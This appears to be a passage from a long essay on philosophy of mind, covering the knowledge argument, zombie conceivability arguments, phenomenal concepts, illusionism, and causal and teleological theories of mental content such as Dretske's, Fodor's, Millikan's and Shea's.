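Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis held that Mary gains abilities, not information. She can now recognize, imagine and remember red, and physicalists never claimed that reading could teach every skill. Martine Nida-Rümelin's variation on the story makes this reply look inadequate. In her version, Mary first sees patches of color that nobody names for her. She can now imagine those colors, but she may wonder which of them ripe tomatoes have. She may guess wrong, which suggests that there is a fact for her to be wrong about.

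The remaining reply is that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Someone who knows that Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn* may be surprised to hear that Mark Twain wrote it, though it is the same fact. Similarly, Mary may have already known which brain state seeing a tomato causes, and now knows that state as "this". As Chalmers notes in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, this reply accepts that Mary gains factual knowledge she could not have deduced in her room. It therefore accepts the gap and denies only that the gap reveals a further fact.

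### Zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is a physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experiences. It winces and complains when it burns its hand, but it feels no pain. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers begins with the simplest form of the argument.

1. We can conceive of a world physically identical to ours in which nobody has any experiences.
2. If we can conceive of such a world, it is possible.
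3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Step 3 follows from supervenience. If physical facts fix all the others, the same dots can't make a different picture.

Chalmers counts something as conceivable only if even ideal reasoning would reveal no contradiction in it. He sets this standard because people can entertain a false mathematical claim when the proof against it is too long for them to find. For his argument, it would be enough to conceive of a physical duplicate who briefly sees a slightly different shade from the original at one point in the background, rather than a zombie with no consciousness at all.

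Physicalists usually object to step 2 by pointing to water. Before chemists discovered its composition, people could coherently suppose that water was not H2O. Yet if water is H2O, water without H2O is impossible. So we can conceive of some things that are impossible, and zombies may be among them.

Chalmers answers that people who seem to imagine water without H2O might be imagining a planet whose lakes contain a clear liquid made of some other chemical, XYZ. Such a planet is possible, and their only mistake is calling the liquid "water".

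We can describe the XYZ planet in two ways. If we discovered that our own lakes had always contained XYZ, we would conclude that water is XYZ. But if our lakes contain H2O and we are describing how things might have been, we should say that the XYZ planet has no water, only something that looks like it. The "two dimensions" are these two ways of judging a sentence against a possible world. Chalmers claims that anything ideally conceivable is true of some possible world when we treat that world as our own. The water example fits this claim because "water is not H2O" is true of the XYZ planet when we treat it as ours.

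The two ways of judging give the same answer for experience. Anything that feels like pain is pain, whereas XYZ can look like water without being water. So a physicalist can't say that people who imagine zombies have imagined a possible world but wrongly described it as lacking experience.

A physicalist can still reply that "mass" may refer to whatever actually makes things resist acceleration, and that something else could play that role in another world. The zombie world might then match the structure of our physics but have something different filling the roles that physics describes. Chalmers therefore concludes only that either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true. According to Russellian monism, matter has an inner nature that physics doesn't describe, and this nature either is experience or makes up experience when suitably organized. Whether this counts as physicalism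 depends on whether that inner nature counts as physical. Strawson, who holds a similar view, says that it does.

Even a successful zombie argument wouldn't refute a naturalist who accepts basic laws linking brains with experiences. DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, recall Chalmers's proposal to add the properties that make experiences feel as they do, much as James Clerk Maxwell added electromagnetic properties to those that physicists had inherited from Newton.

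### From conceivable to possible

In the 2020 survey by Bourget and Chalmers, about 16% of philosophers called zombies inconceivable, 37% called them conceivable but impossible, and 24% called them possible. The largest group therefore accepts step 1 and rejects step 2.

Some who reject step 1 think "conscious" simply means having states with a certain function. A zombie has states with the same function, so it would be conscious by definition. Others suspect that we would find a contradiction in the idea of a zombie if we knew or thought enough. Chalmers replies that defining experience by its function is the only remotely plausible way to connect it with physical concepts. This reply relies on his disputed premise that experience is more than structure and dynamics.

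The philosopher John Perry objected that zombies seem conceivable only to people who already think consciousness does nothing. This is wrong as stated, because many physicalists find zombies conceivable and also think consciousness affects behavior.

The challenge to Step 2 is harder to answer. A physicalist can say that brain states necessitate experiences even though no amount of reasoning would reveal the connection. In *Modality and the Mind-Body Problem*, Chalmers objects that there are no other plausible examples of such necessities and no good explanation of how there could be any. His critics Goff, Lee and Levine defend the idea of such necessities in different ways.

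In *The Ontology of Subjective Physicalism*, Howell (2009) argues that step 2, Chalmers's principle that conceivability implies possibility, is self-defeating. It seems conceivable that even the best reasoners sometimes conceive of something impossible. If so, the principle implies that this is possible. But the principle must hold necessarily if it holds at all, so Howell concludes that it is false.

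Chalmers could reply that an ideal reasoner would find a contradiction in Howell's supposition. Howell asks what "ideal" means here. If an ideal reasoner is someone who never makes a mistake about what is possible, nobody can establish that zombies are ideally conceivable without first establishing that they are possible. Chalmers rightly points out that we know some things about ideal reasoners, such as that they can't conceive of 0 being equal to 1, but zombies are a much less obvious case. Howell's objection leaves the apparent conceivability of zombies as only weak evidence against physicalism, though it doesn't show that zombies are impossible.

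### Physical, but out of reach

Howell also thinks that people have drawn the wrong lesson from Mary. He borrows an objection from the philosopher Paul Churchland. Suppose that minds consist of an immaterial stuff called ectoplasm, and that Mary has learned all about ectoplasm from her black-and-white screen. She would be just as surprised when she first saw red. Howell concludes that her lessons were incomplete because they were objective, not because of their subject matter. An objective theory, as he defines it, can't require anyone to enter a state in order to understand that state fully, but some states can be fully understood only by entering them.

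According to Howell's subjective physicalism, everything is physical, and physics may be able to describe every property, but it can't describe every property completely. When Mary sees red, she grasps a new aspect of a brain property she already knew about.

Howell compares the subjective and physical aspects of a brain property to the front and back halves of an atom as the ancient atomists imagined it. Nobody can separate the halves, so listing them beside the atom would count the same thing twice. In the same way, neither aspect can exist without the other, so zombies are impossible.

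This illustrates well how a description can be incomplete even though the inventory is complete. But nobody can see why a brain property must have a feel, whereas anyone can see why an object that takes up space must have two halves. Howell takes it to be simply a fact that some physical states feel like something. Naturalism would then be incomplete in sense (b), because nobody could find the explanation, but not in sense (c), because nothing would be missing from the inventory.

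DeBrota and List also object to purely objective descriptions, but they propose changing the list of facts. They note that Chalmers and the physicalists both try to describe one objective world as a well-informed outsider would see it. DeBrota and List suggest that some facts hold only from a subject's own point of view, rather than adding new properties to that world. This idea matters more to why I am this person than to why brain states feel like something.

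Colin McGinn has argued since 1989 that experience has an entirely natural explanation that human minds can't grasp, just as a monkey can't grasp what an electron is. He calls this limitation cognitive closure. People learn about experience through introspection, which doesn't reveal the brain. They learn about the brain through the senses, which reveal only things in space. McGinn thinks that theories designed to explain what the senses reveal will never include the property that links the brain to experience.

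If McGinn is right, naturalism is incomplete only in sense (b). But physicists have formed concepts of many things that nobody can perceive, and McGinn can't point to the missing property to show that it exists. Continued failure to explain experience would fit his view, but it would fit just as well if the explanation were merely difficult or if there were none.

### Why was Mark Twain Samuel Clemens?

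In *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, Papineau (2010) defends the reply that identities need no explanation, whether between Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens or between pain and the firing of C-fibers. On his view, physicalists have nothing left to explain.

Papineau says people keep asking for an explanation of pain because they don't fully believe that pain is a brain state. Even committed physicalists say that the brain "generates" experience or "gives rise to" it. Those words suit two separate things, such as fire and smoke, but not H2O and water, which are the same thing. At first glance, zombies (physical duplicates of us without experience) also seem possible to physicalists, whereas nobody who knows that "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same Roman is tempted to imagine Cicero existing without Tully.

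Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker supported a similar position in 1999, arguing that scientists can't deduce even ordinary identities, such as that water is H2O, from the physical facts by reasoning alone. If so, being unable to deduce that pain is C-fiber firing is no more reason to doubt that identity than to doubt that water is H2O.

Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, reply that anyone with enough information could deduce ordinary identities. They imagine someone who agrees that Clemens published *Huckleberry Finn* under the name "Mark Twain" and did everything else credited to Twain, but insists that Twain never existed. No further fact could make this person right. Similarly, someone who knew everything that DNA does in reproduction and development could work out that genes are DNA. But nobody could work out from what C-fibers do that their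 firing is pain. Physicalists have to add this identity as an extra principle, which plays the same part in their explanations as a dualist's law linking brains with experiences.

Papineau counters that we can't deduce "today is Tuesday" from the physical facts either, and nobody finds that mysterious. The example does little to help his case, because Chalmers and Jackson already allow an exception for facts about who one is and what time it is.

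Chalmers and Jackson are right that an unexplained identity leaves something for people to wonder about, but they haven't shown that the identity is false. The identity can also explain how pain affects behavior, which a dualist's law can't. If pain is the firing of C-fibers, it makes people pull their hands away from hot stoves, because the firing does. A dualist who says that pain is something extra, attached to the firing by a law, must accept that pain does nothing or that the movement has two independent causes, if causal closure holds.

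### Special concepts of experience

Physicalists still need to explain why this identity is so much harder to believe than the others. Many try to do so by appealing to phenomenal concepts, the concepts people use to think about their own experiences. Chalmers (2006) describes several versions of this approach in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*.

- **Recognitional.** A hiker can learn to spot a kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany. People may recognize pain in a similar way, without knowing any neuroscience.
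- **Indexical.** Someone with a perfect map may still not know where "here" is. Perhaps people think of an experience as "this state" and can't tell which brain state that is.
- **Quotational.** A thought about an experience may contain the experience, much as a sentence can contain a word in quotation marks.

Papineau uses the last idea to explain why people resist the identity. When they think about the experience of red, they often see or imagine something red. When they think about neurons in the visual cortex, they don't, so they conclude that the neurons leave the experience out. This is a mistake, because a thought can refer to an experience without containing it.

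If one of these accounts is correct, physicalists can explain why there seems to be a gap. Chalmers raises a dilemma for all such accounts by asking whether zombies would also have whatever feature makes our concepts of experience special.

If we can conceive of zombies that lack the feature, then physics doesn't explain it, and physicalists have replaced one explanatory gap with another. If instead any physical duplicate of us must have the feature, then Mary's zombie twin has it. When the twin leaves her room, she gains the ability to sort red things, and she can think "I am in this state now", but she doesn't learn what seeing red is like, because for her it isn't like anything. So the feature doesn't explain what Mary learns.

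Carruthers and Veillet, in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (2007), deny that the zombie is worse off. When a zombie says that it is conscious, it is talking about the state that its own concept picks out. It is in that state, so what it says is true. Chalmers asks us to imagine two zombies arguing about whether zombies are conscious in a sense that goes beyond any function. Surely the zombie who denies it is right.

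Murillo-Lara instead objects that zombies lack a whole kind of mental state that people have. If sharing our situation requires having all our psychological attributes, zombies cannot share it, so Chalmers can't use them to test what the special concepts explain.

The dilemma remains a serious problem for physicalists who want to explain Mary's knowledge itself, but they could aim to explain only her behavior. Mary's zombie twin would gasp when she first saw a red tomato, say that she finally knew what red was like, and perhaps argue that there is an explanatory gap. A physical account of her brain would explain all of this, and the same account would explain why real people do these things.

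### Why do people say that there is a gap?

In 2018 Chalmers gave the name "meta-problem" to the problem of explaining why people think there is a hard problem. What people say is behavior, so in his terms this is an easy problem. Mary could begin to solve it. In Jackson's story, she discovers how light from the sky acts on the retina and nervous system, and how this leads the vocal cords and lungs to produce the sentence "The sky is blue". She could also explain what she exclaims when she leaves the room. If causal closure holds, physical causes are enough to produce her words, and anything non-physical about her experience plays no part in producing them.

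Jackson originally accepted that the feel of an experience makes no difference to the physical world. To an inexperienced moviegoer, the image of Lee Marvin's fist seems to knock back the image of John Wayne's head, though the projector and the film produce both. In the same way, Jackson suggested, the brain produces both the hurtfulness of pain and the cry that follows. He also observed that a report in one newspaper can be good evidence of a similar report in another, even though neither caused the other.

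In a later essay, *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson changed his mind and concluded that Mary could, in principle, have worked out in her room what red is like. He argued that we can use one newspaper as evidence about another only because we know how events cause newspaper reports. He proposed a rough rule that people shouldn't hold opinions that go beyond what the best account of those opinions' causes requires. Mary's opinion about red has purely physical causes, so Jackson argued that it gives her no reason to believe in anything non-physical.

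Papineau makes a similar argument using probability. Evidence supports a theory only if it is more likely under that theory than under its rivals. If non-physical experiences have no physical effects, people are equally likely to believe in dualism whether it is true or false, so the fact that they find it convincing is not evidence for it.

Neither argument works without causal closure. Dualists who think that minds move matter can reject both, but they must find physical events without sufficient physical causes. Russellian monists can avoid both arguments more easily by saying that experience is the inner nature of the physical causes themselves. Other dualists may reply that their evidence is the pain itself, with which they are directly acquainted, and not their belief in it. These are fair replies, but someone who makes them is no longer relying on how convincing people find the gap.

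Papineau reviews several possible causes of the dualist intuition, and each proposal seems to predict too much or too little.

| Possible cause | How it would work | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | Religion and older science taught people to be dualists. | The intuition should fade in a physicalist culture, which Papineau doubts. |
| Two mental systems | From infancy, people use one system to think about minds and another for objects. | Beliefs that don't feel like anything should seem non-physical too, but they don't. |
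| Experiences inside thoughts | Thinking about red brings red to mind, and thinking about neurons doesn't. | "John's most noticeable experience" may not bring red to mind either, yet people readily accept that it could be an experience of red. |
| Separate mental files | The brain can't merge its information about pain with its information about C-fibers. | It should be equally hard to believe that redness is a way of reflecting light. |

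Jackson offers another explanation. Someone who lands in Chicago and wants to know if the weather is typical has to collect information from many places. Jackson thinks people also learn about complicated relations when they see red, but instantly, as if they were noticing a simple property like roundness. Since no simple physical property fits what they seem to notice, they conclude that they have noticed a non-physical one.

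It is also unclear how many people have the intuition. Papineau thinks nearly everyone does, but surveys have found both laypeople and philosophers divided. Laypeople's answers about consciousness are linked to their belief in a soul, which suggests that culture matters. None of this refutes Papineau, because he is describing a first impression that people may later overrule.

### Could experience be an illusion?

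Illusionists such as Dennett and Keith Frankish take the meta-problem further than Jackson did. If scientists can explain everything people say and believe about the felt quality of experience without mentioning such a quality, illusionists see no reason to believe in it. They agree that people are in pain and see colors, but they think introspection misrepresents these states as having a special inner quality. Dennett compared this to icons on a computer screen. A picture of a blue folder helps the user manage files, but nothing inside the machine is blue or shaped like a folder.

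Critics reply that the appearance of an experience is already an experience. A straight stick can look bent in water, but the person who sees it that way is still having an experience. Someone who seems to themselves to be in agony is suffering, whatever the cause.

Illusionists answer that "seems" can just mean that the brain represents something as being so and inclines the person to judge that it is. They add that people often misjudge their own experience. For example, many believe they see color clearly across their whole visual field, yet they can't name the color of a playing card at the edge of that field.

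The playing card example shows that people can be wrong about how much they experience, but not that they can be wrong about whether they experience anything. It is very hard to believe that a burn has no felt quality. Illusionists predict this reaction, so it doesn't refute them by itself, but their correct prediction doesn't show that the quality is unreal either. Physicalists also don't need to deny the quality to solve the meta-problem, because if pain is a brain state, it can help cause what people say about it.

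Illusionists say that the brain represents qualities that don't exist, so they also have to explain how a physical state can be about anything, and how it can be wrong.

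## Can causes alone make a thought about something?

Illusionists claim that a brain can be wrong about its own experiences, which requires some of its states to be about something. Most physical things aren't about anything. A puddle, for example, isn't about the rain that filled it. In 1874 the philosopher Franz Brentano argued that every mental state is directed at an object and that no physical state is. For example, people who love always love someone or something, and people who judge judge something to be so. Brentano treated this directedness, or intentionality, as the mark of the mental.

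His claim has apparent exceptions. Someone can feel gloomy without being gloomy about anything, and a road map is about roads although it has no mind. The map is a weak exception, because it gets its meaning from the people who make and use it. But thoughts can't all get their meaning from other thoughts, so naturalists have to explain how some thoughts have meaning on their own.

A causal account of thought has to allow for false thoughts. Smoke means that there is a fire only if there is one, but the thought that there is a fire can be false and still be about fire.

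A causal account of thought also has to allow for thoughts about absent and unreal things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out an argument from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A physical relation can hold only between things that exist, so the sun can't shine on a garden that doesn't exist. Yet a child can love Santa and hope to meet a unicorn. Chisholm concluded that a thought's being about something can't be a physical relation.

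### A cow on a dark night

A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy, apparently because Judy was in front of the camera. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, examples like this led philosophers in the 1970s to try to explain meaning by causes instead of resemblance. On the simplest causal theory, a mental state represents whatever causes it.

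Suppose that whenever a farmer thinks "horse", her brain is in a state we can call H. On the simplest causal theory, whatever causes H is part of what H means. Horses cause H, but on dark nights cows sometimes cause it too. We want to say that H means "horse" and that the farmer has mistaken a cow for a horse. But the theory implies that H means "horse or cow on a dark night", so she was right. She could never be wrong, because anything else that caused H would also be part of its meaning.

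The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, since a disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B". Boghossian points out in *Naturalizing Content* that the problem doesn't arise only from mistakes. If someone asks the farmer which animal wins the Kentucky Derby, the question causes H, but H doesn't mean "horse or question about the Derby".

Counting only the causes of H that operate under good conditions, such as daylight, would rule out cows, but not questions or the pattern of light that a horse casts on the farmer's retina. A theorist needs a rule that selects horses from all the causes of H, and the rule can't mention meanings or intentions, because those are what it is supposed to explain.

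### Dretske's doorbell

Fred Dretske based his rule on information. In his strict sense, state A indicates state B if and only if, given certain background conditions, the probability of B given A is 1. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells, but it no longer does if squirrels learn to ring them.

By this standard, H doesn't indicate horses, because sometimes the animal is a cow. Dretske therefore added that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, and a state can have a function it fails to perform. While the farmer was learning to recognize horses in daylight, H occurred only when there was a horse, and learning gave H control over what she did because H indicated horses. When a cow triggers H years later, H still has the function of indicating horses but fails to perform it.

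Fodor objected that a cow seen on a dark night during the lessons would also have triggered H, so we could equally say that the farmer learned to recognize horses-or-cows-at-night. Her teacher meant her to learn "horse", but the teacher's intentions are themselves thoughts, so the theory can't use them. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, adds that learners make mistakes throughout their training, so the perfect correlation that Dretske needs hardly ever exists. If he settles for an imperfect one, H correlates with many things, and the theory doesn't determine which of them H is about.

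Philosophers also test these theories on a frog that shoots out its tongue at any dark, moving speck, whether it is a fly or a pellet on a wire. Nobody trains the frog, so the relevant function has to come from evolution. If some of the specks in its ancestors' ponds weren't flies, the state in the frog's brain never indicated flies in the strict sense. If all of them were flies, it indicated flies and specks equally well. Either way, we can't use Dretske's rule to show that the frog has made a mistake about the pellet.

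### Fodor's dependence

Fodor noticed that the farmer's mistakes depend on her successes. Cows on dark nights cause H only because they look like horses, and horses cause H. He proposed that H means "horse" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that horses cause H.
2. If anything else causes H, its doing so depends on horses causing H, but horses causing H doesn't depend on it.
3. This dependence holds at each moment, and isn't just a matter of which connection came first.

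The cow example passes this test. If horses stopped causing H, cows on dark nights would stop causing it too. If cows stopped causing H, perhaps because the farmer bought a flashlight, horses would still cause it. The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dog, which salivates at a bell only because it once salivated at food, but whose saliva doesn't mean "food".

Fodor's conditions favor "small dark moving thing" over "fly" as what the frog represents. If someone painted the local flies white, the flies would no longer trigger a snap, but dark pellets still would. If small dark moving things stopped triggering snaps, flies would stop too. So a frog that swallows a pellet hasn't misrepresented anything.

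A surgeon could also trigger H with an electrode, presumably even if horses no longer caused H. That would violate the second condition, and the same problem arises for almost any brain state. The theory may also be circular. H is a chemical event in the brain, and it is odd that a cow's power to cause it should depend on a horse's. The obvious explanation is that H means "horse" and the farmer mistakes the cow for a horse, but Fodor can't use it, because he needs the dependence to explain what H means.

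### What natural selection favored

In the 1980s Ruth Millikan and others began to explain meaning in terms of biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped our ancestors survive and thumping didn't. A heart that can't pump still has that function, and a brain state might likewise have the function of matching something in the world even when it fails to.

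Millikan explains what a state represents by looking at the systems that use it. On her theory, the state represents whatever had to be true in the past for using it to bring the benefit that made those systems spread. The frog's tongue-snapping system spread because it fed frogs, and it fed them only when there was food where they snapped. So the state that triggers the snap means "food there", and it is mistaken when a pellet causes it.

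Explaining thoughts about horses takes an extra step, because people learn to recognize horses. Millikan holds that natural selection favored mechanisms for learning to identify kinds of animals. In the farmer, such a mechanism has acquired the narrower function of identifying horses, so she is mistaken when she takes the cow for a horse.

Paul Pietroski tested this theory with imaginary creatures called kimus. A mutation makes some kimus enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorfs, which hunt kimus in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things cause in a kimu means something like "fewer snorfs this way". Millikan accepts this result, but Pietroski thinks it is absurd, because a kimu may know nothing about snorfs and would run toward a red flag even if it were surrounded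 by them.

Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the representation. On her theory, a perceptual state represents something if natural selection favored the system for producing that state in response to that thing. The visual system also responds to the light on the retina, but Neander holds that the state doesn't represent the light, because the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way around.

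Kimus then represent red, and the frog represents something small, dark and moving. A frog's eyes can't respond to how nutritious a fly is, so natural selection can't have favored them for doing so. The frog isn't wrong about the pellet, but a brain-damaged frog that attacks the experimenter's hand is. Neander applies the theory to perception, so it covers only part of the farmer's case. The farmer's eyes may correctly represent a large four-legged shape, but the theory doesn't explain how her thought "horse" gets its meaning.

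Millikan and Neander agree about how frogs evolved and catch flies, so it is hard to see what further fact about the frog could settle their dispute. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, accept that the frog's state has no exact meaning. This seems right for a frog, but it is harder to accept for a person who thinks about horses.

### Shea's explanations

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from the way psychologists use representations to explain behavior. He defines a task function as an outcome that a system can bring about in varied circumstances, and that evolution, learning or its contribution to the system's survival has stabilized. Catching flies is one of the frog's task functions. For Shea, a part of the system represents something if its correlation with that thing plays an *unmediated* role in explaining how the system performs its task functions.

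The state in the frog's brain correlates with small dark moving things, but this helps to explain how the frog feeds itself only if we add that such things are usually flies. The state's correlation with flies explains the feeding without that addition. So the state represents a fly at a certain place, and it is wrong when a pellet triggers it. Shea admits that his condition doesn't distinguish between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", and he thinks that a system this simple has no more exact content.

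As a rough test, he also suggests asking which correlation would most improve the system's performance if it were stronger. Suppose an animal has learned to approach horses for a reward. It would earn more rewards if its internal state tracked horses more closely, but tracking horses-or-cows-at-night more closely wouldn't help nearly as much. By this test, the animal's response to a cow at night is therefore a mistake.

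This is probably the most convincing of the repairs, partly because Shea attempts less. He sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious thoughts, so his theory doesn't cover the farmer. According to Shea's summary, the philosopher Frances Egan also objects that the account has a pragmatic element he hasn't recognized and that it gives contents no role in explanation. Shea had already argued in the book that the account relies on causal explanations, which are as objective here as in any other science.

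### Unicorns and tomorrow

Most of these theorists hope to explain simple representations first, then explain complex ones as combinations of them. A thought about a unicorn might combine thoughts about horses and horns, which exist and can cause thoughts about them. If so, Chisholm was wrong to infer from thoughts about nonexistent things that aboutness can't depend on physical relations.

Thoughts about things that didn't cause them are harder to explain. Astronomers once explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit by a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Thoughts about Vulcan might be built from simpler thoughts, such as "planet" and "orbit". A thought about tomorrow isn't caused by tomorrow either, but it isn't obvious what simpler thoughts it could be built from. Philosophers also disagree about which thoughts are simple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no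 naturalistic theory yet makes it clear how people think about democracy, virtue or quarks.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke published the most difficult test case in 1982, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. Kripke then defines another function, "quus":

- If *x* and *y* are both less than 57, *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*.
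- Otherwise, *x* quus *y* = 5.

All of her past sums fit quus as well as they fit plus. If she had meant quus by "+" all along, she should now answer 5. Kripke asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

Kripke had several objections to the reply that she was always disposed to answer 125. Her dispositions don't cover every sum, because some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. She may also be disposed to make mistakes, such as regularly forgetting to carry. Her dispositions would then match a function that includes those errors, so her wrong answers would count as correct. The cow on a dark night raised the same problem. Finally, if she means plus, then she *should* answer 125, but a disposition concerns only what she would answer.

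Causal theories have a further difficulty with addition, which is an abstract function and doesn't cause anything. Their defenders usually reply that causes are sufficient for meaning but not necessary, and that "+" may get its meaning in another way, perhaps from how people use it with other symbols.

Millikan answers with the example of male hoverflies, which chase females by turning at an angle that depends on how the female's image moves across the eye. No hoverfly has ever tried every angle, so a rule with a bizarre exception for some untried angle would fit the flies' past behavior just as well. But only the simple rule explains why their ancestors found mates. David Lewis similarly held that some properties are more natural than others and so are better candidates for what people mean, which makes plus a better candidate than quus.

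One could also look at how the woman adds. She works digit by digit, carries, and never checks whether a number has reached 57. Kripke would answer that her words for these steps are open to equally strange interpretations. That is true, but it is a reason to appeal to naturalness at some point. Physicists have to do the same, because every past observation of gravity also fits a law that changes in the future. None of this explains why she *should* say 125, unless "should" just means that 125 is the correct answer for the function she has in mind.

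Kripke's quus problem is no easier for people who reject naturalism. Kripke also considered the idea that meaning plus is an experience with its own distinctive feel. Suppose someone has a particular headache whenever she thinks of "+". She can't work out 68 + 57 from the headache. A non-physical state would need some feature that made 125 the correct answer rather than 5, and calling the state non-physical doesn't supply one.

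### Is the project on course?

According to Buckner, some philosophers think the theories of the 1980s and 1990s left us with more promising options than we need, while others think they failed. Egan, in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, argues that they failed because the relations they use between a thought and a cow hold equally between the thought and a temporary stage of a cow. Shea is more hopeful. He points out that psychologists have used representations to explain many abilities, from reaching for an object to parsing a sentence, without waiting for a theory of what makes a representation represent anything.

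Buckner proposes that a representation is about whatever the learner's own corrections tend to tie it to more closely. When the farmer walks up to the animal and it moos, she is surprised, and next time she looks for horns. Over the years, such corrections tie H more closely to horses and less closely to cows, so H means "horse". This account fits the example well and doesn't require her lessons to have been free of mistakes. It is less helpful for explaining mistakes that could never lead to a surprise.

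### Perhaps thoughts aren't about anything

The philosopher Alex Rosenberg thinks that naturalists should stop trying to explain how causes make a thought about something. In *The Disenchanted Naturalist's Guide to Reality*, an essay for the National Humanities Center, he argues that physics fixes all the facts and that the brain can't store information in sentences, even though introspection suggests it does. He concludes that thoughts aren't really about anything. He thinks words aren't either, because their meaning depends on speakers' beliefs and desires.

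Critics object that Rosenberg refutes himself. His essay seems to be about the brain, and he presumably wants readers to believe it. If he is right, nobody can believe his conclusion or have a reason for it, since beliefs and reasons are about things.

Paul and Patricia Churchland, who defended related views, compared this charge to an argument someone might once have made for vital spirit: if there is no vital spirit, then the person denying it has none, so that person is dead and their words mean nothing. This argument fails because it assumes the disputed theory of life. Rosenberg can similarly say that his critics assume a false theory of assertion. But people who gave up vital spirit had another account of being alive, and Rosenberg needs another account of what makes his essay true and his opponents' essays false. Without one, it isn't clear what he is asking anyone to accept.

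His argument is also weak because brain states could be about things even if the brain contains no sentences. Shea describes cells in a rat's hippocampus that each respond to a particular place. The pattern of connections among them matches the distances between the places, and rats use it to plan short routes. This pattern looks much more like a map than a sentence, and a map can be wrong about the places it represents.

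### Meaning from experience

Other philosophers think that naturalists are wrong to start with causes. In 2002 Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued that some intentionality comes from experience alone. Two people could have exactly the same experience even if one were seeing a real red apple and the other were hallucinating. It would seem to both that there was a red apple in front of them, so they would share a thought that could be true or false. Horgan and Tienson add that experience depends only on what is inside a person. If so, some thoughts have the meaning they do regardless of their causes in the outside world.

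Dretske and Michael Tye accept the link between experience and intentionality but reverse the order of explanation. They hold that an experience feels as it does because of what it represents, and that what it represents depends partly on the environment. The example of the apple doesn't show whether experience explains intentionality or the reverse.

Angela Mendelovici, who also bases intentionality on experience, raises a different problem for causal theories. Some philosophers think that nothing outside the mind is colored. If they are right, the experience of red misrepresents tomatoes every time, and no red thing has ever caused it. They may be wrong, but a theory of meaning shouldn't by itself rule out their view.

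This approach suits sensations better than abstract thoughts. It isn't plausible that how a thought feels determines whether it is about inflation or unemployment. Adam Pautz therefore gives experience a less direct role in belief. On his view, what a person believes depends on what would best make sense of their behavior in light of their experiences. Mendelovici accepts that much of what people take themselves to mean isn't strictly part of their thoughts. The headache example also gives reason to doubt that a feeling could settle what someone means by "+".

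None of these views requires anything non-physical, but Laurence BonJour argues that intentionality does. He imagines a scientist who knows every physical fact about BonJour's brain while BonJour is thinking about dogs. The scientist couldn't tell from the brain alone what BonJour was thinking about. Knowing how the brain had interacted with dogs might help, but BonJour knows what he is thinking about without investigating any such history. He concludes that neither his brain nor its history can make his thought a thought about dogs.

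This doesn't follow. People knew they were drinking water long before anyone knew it was H2O. In the same way, BonJour can know that he is thinking about dogs without knowing what makes this so. It would also be very hard for him to be wrong, because when he thinks "I am thinking about dogs", he uses the same concept of a dog that he is reporting on.

In *Disembodied Souls Are People, Too*, Huemer lists three features of the mind that he says physicalists can't explain: intentionality, free will and the way experiences feel. He supports the claim about intentionality mostly by asking how the physical properties of one object could make it about another. Dretske, Fodor, Millikan, Neander and Shea have all offered answers, and each appeals to more than the object's own properties, such as its history or its causal relations to other things. Their answers may be wrong, but Huemer doesn't explain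 why no answer of this kind could be right.

### Is this the same gap?

Boghossian describes a puzzle that looks a lot like Levine's gap. He finds it hard to see how an arrangement of molecules could guarantee that someone believes Lully was a better composer than Purcell. He thinks the claim that mental facts supervene on physical ones is "hopelessly mysterious" until there is a theory of what connects them.

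But Boghossian also says what would remove the mystery, which is a physical condition that we could recognize as sufficient for having the belief. Any such condition for pain seems to leave out the feeling, but it is much less clear what a good theory of H would leave out. If the theory showed why H is true of horses and false of cows, and why H leads the farmer to fetch a saddle, it would resemble the explanation of heat, in which moving molecules do everything that heat does. A zombie farmer who tried to saddle a cow in the dark would seem to have made a mistake, even though she felt nothing. Horgan and Tienson would deny that she had fully genuine thoughts, but then she lacks experience, and the gap is the hard problem again.

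Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment shows why the two problems may not be fully separable. Particles in a swamp form, by chance, an exact duplicate of Davidson. Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on Millikan's and Neander's theories he has no thoughts, although he talks just as Davidson would. This result is compatible with physicalism, since Davidson's history is as physical as his brain. Some defenders of these theories accept it and say that Swampman only appears to think, as a liquid might look like water without being H2O.

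It is harder to accept that Swampman feels nothing when he burns his hand. If he does have experiences, a tomato presumably looks red to him, and a mental state in which a tomato looks red is already about the tomato. Naturalists who believe this have to explain how some states can be about things without having any history. Those who don't, such as Dretske, have to say that two physically identical people could look at the same tomato while only one of them had any experience of it.

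## Why am I this person and not someone else?

If naturalists explained both experience and intentionality, they could write a complete description of the world, including what every person thinks and feels. Thomas Nagel argued in 1965 that this description would still seem to leave something out. As List recounts, Nagel would find Thomas Nagel in it, along with Nagel's memories and sensations, but he wouldn't find the fact that he was Thomas Nagel. The description wouldn't indicate which person any other reader was, either.

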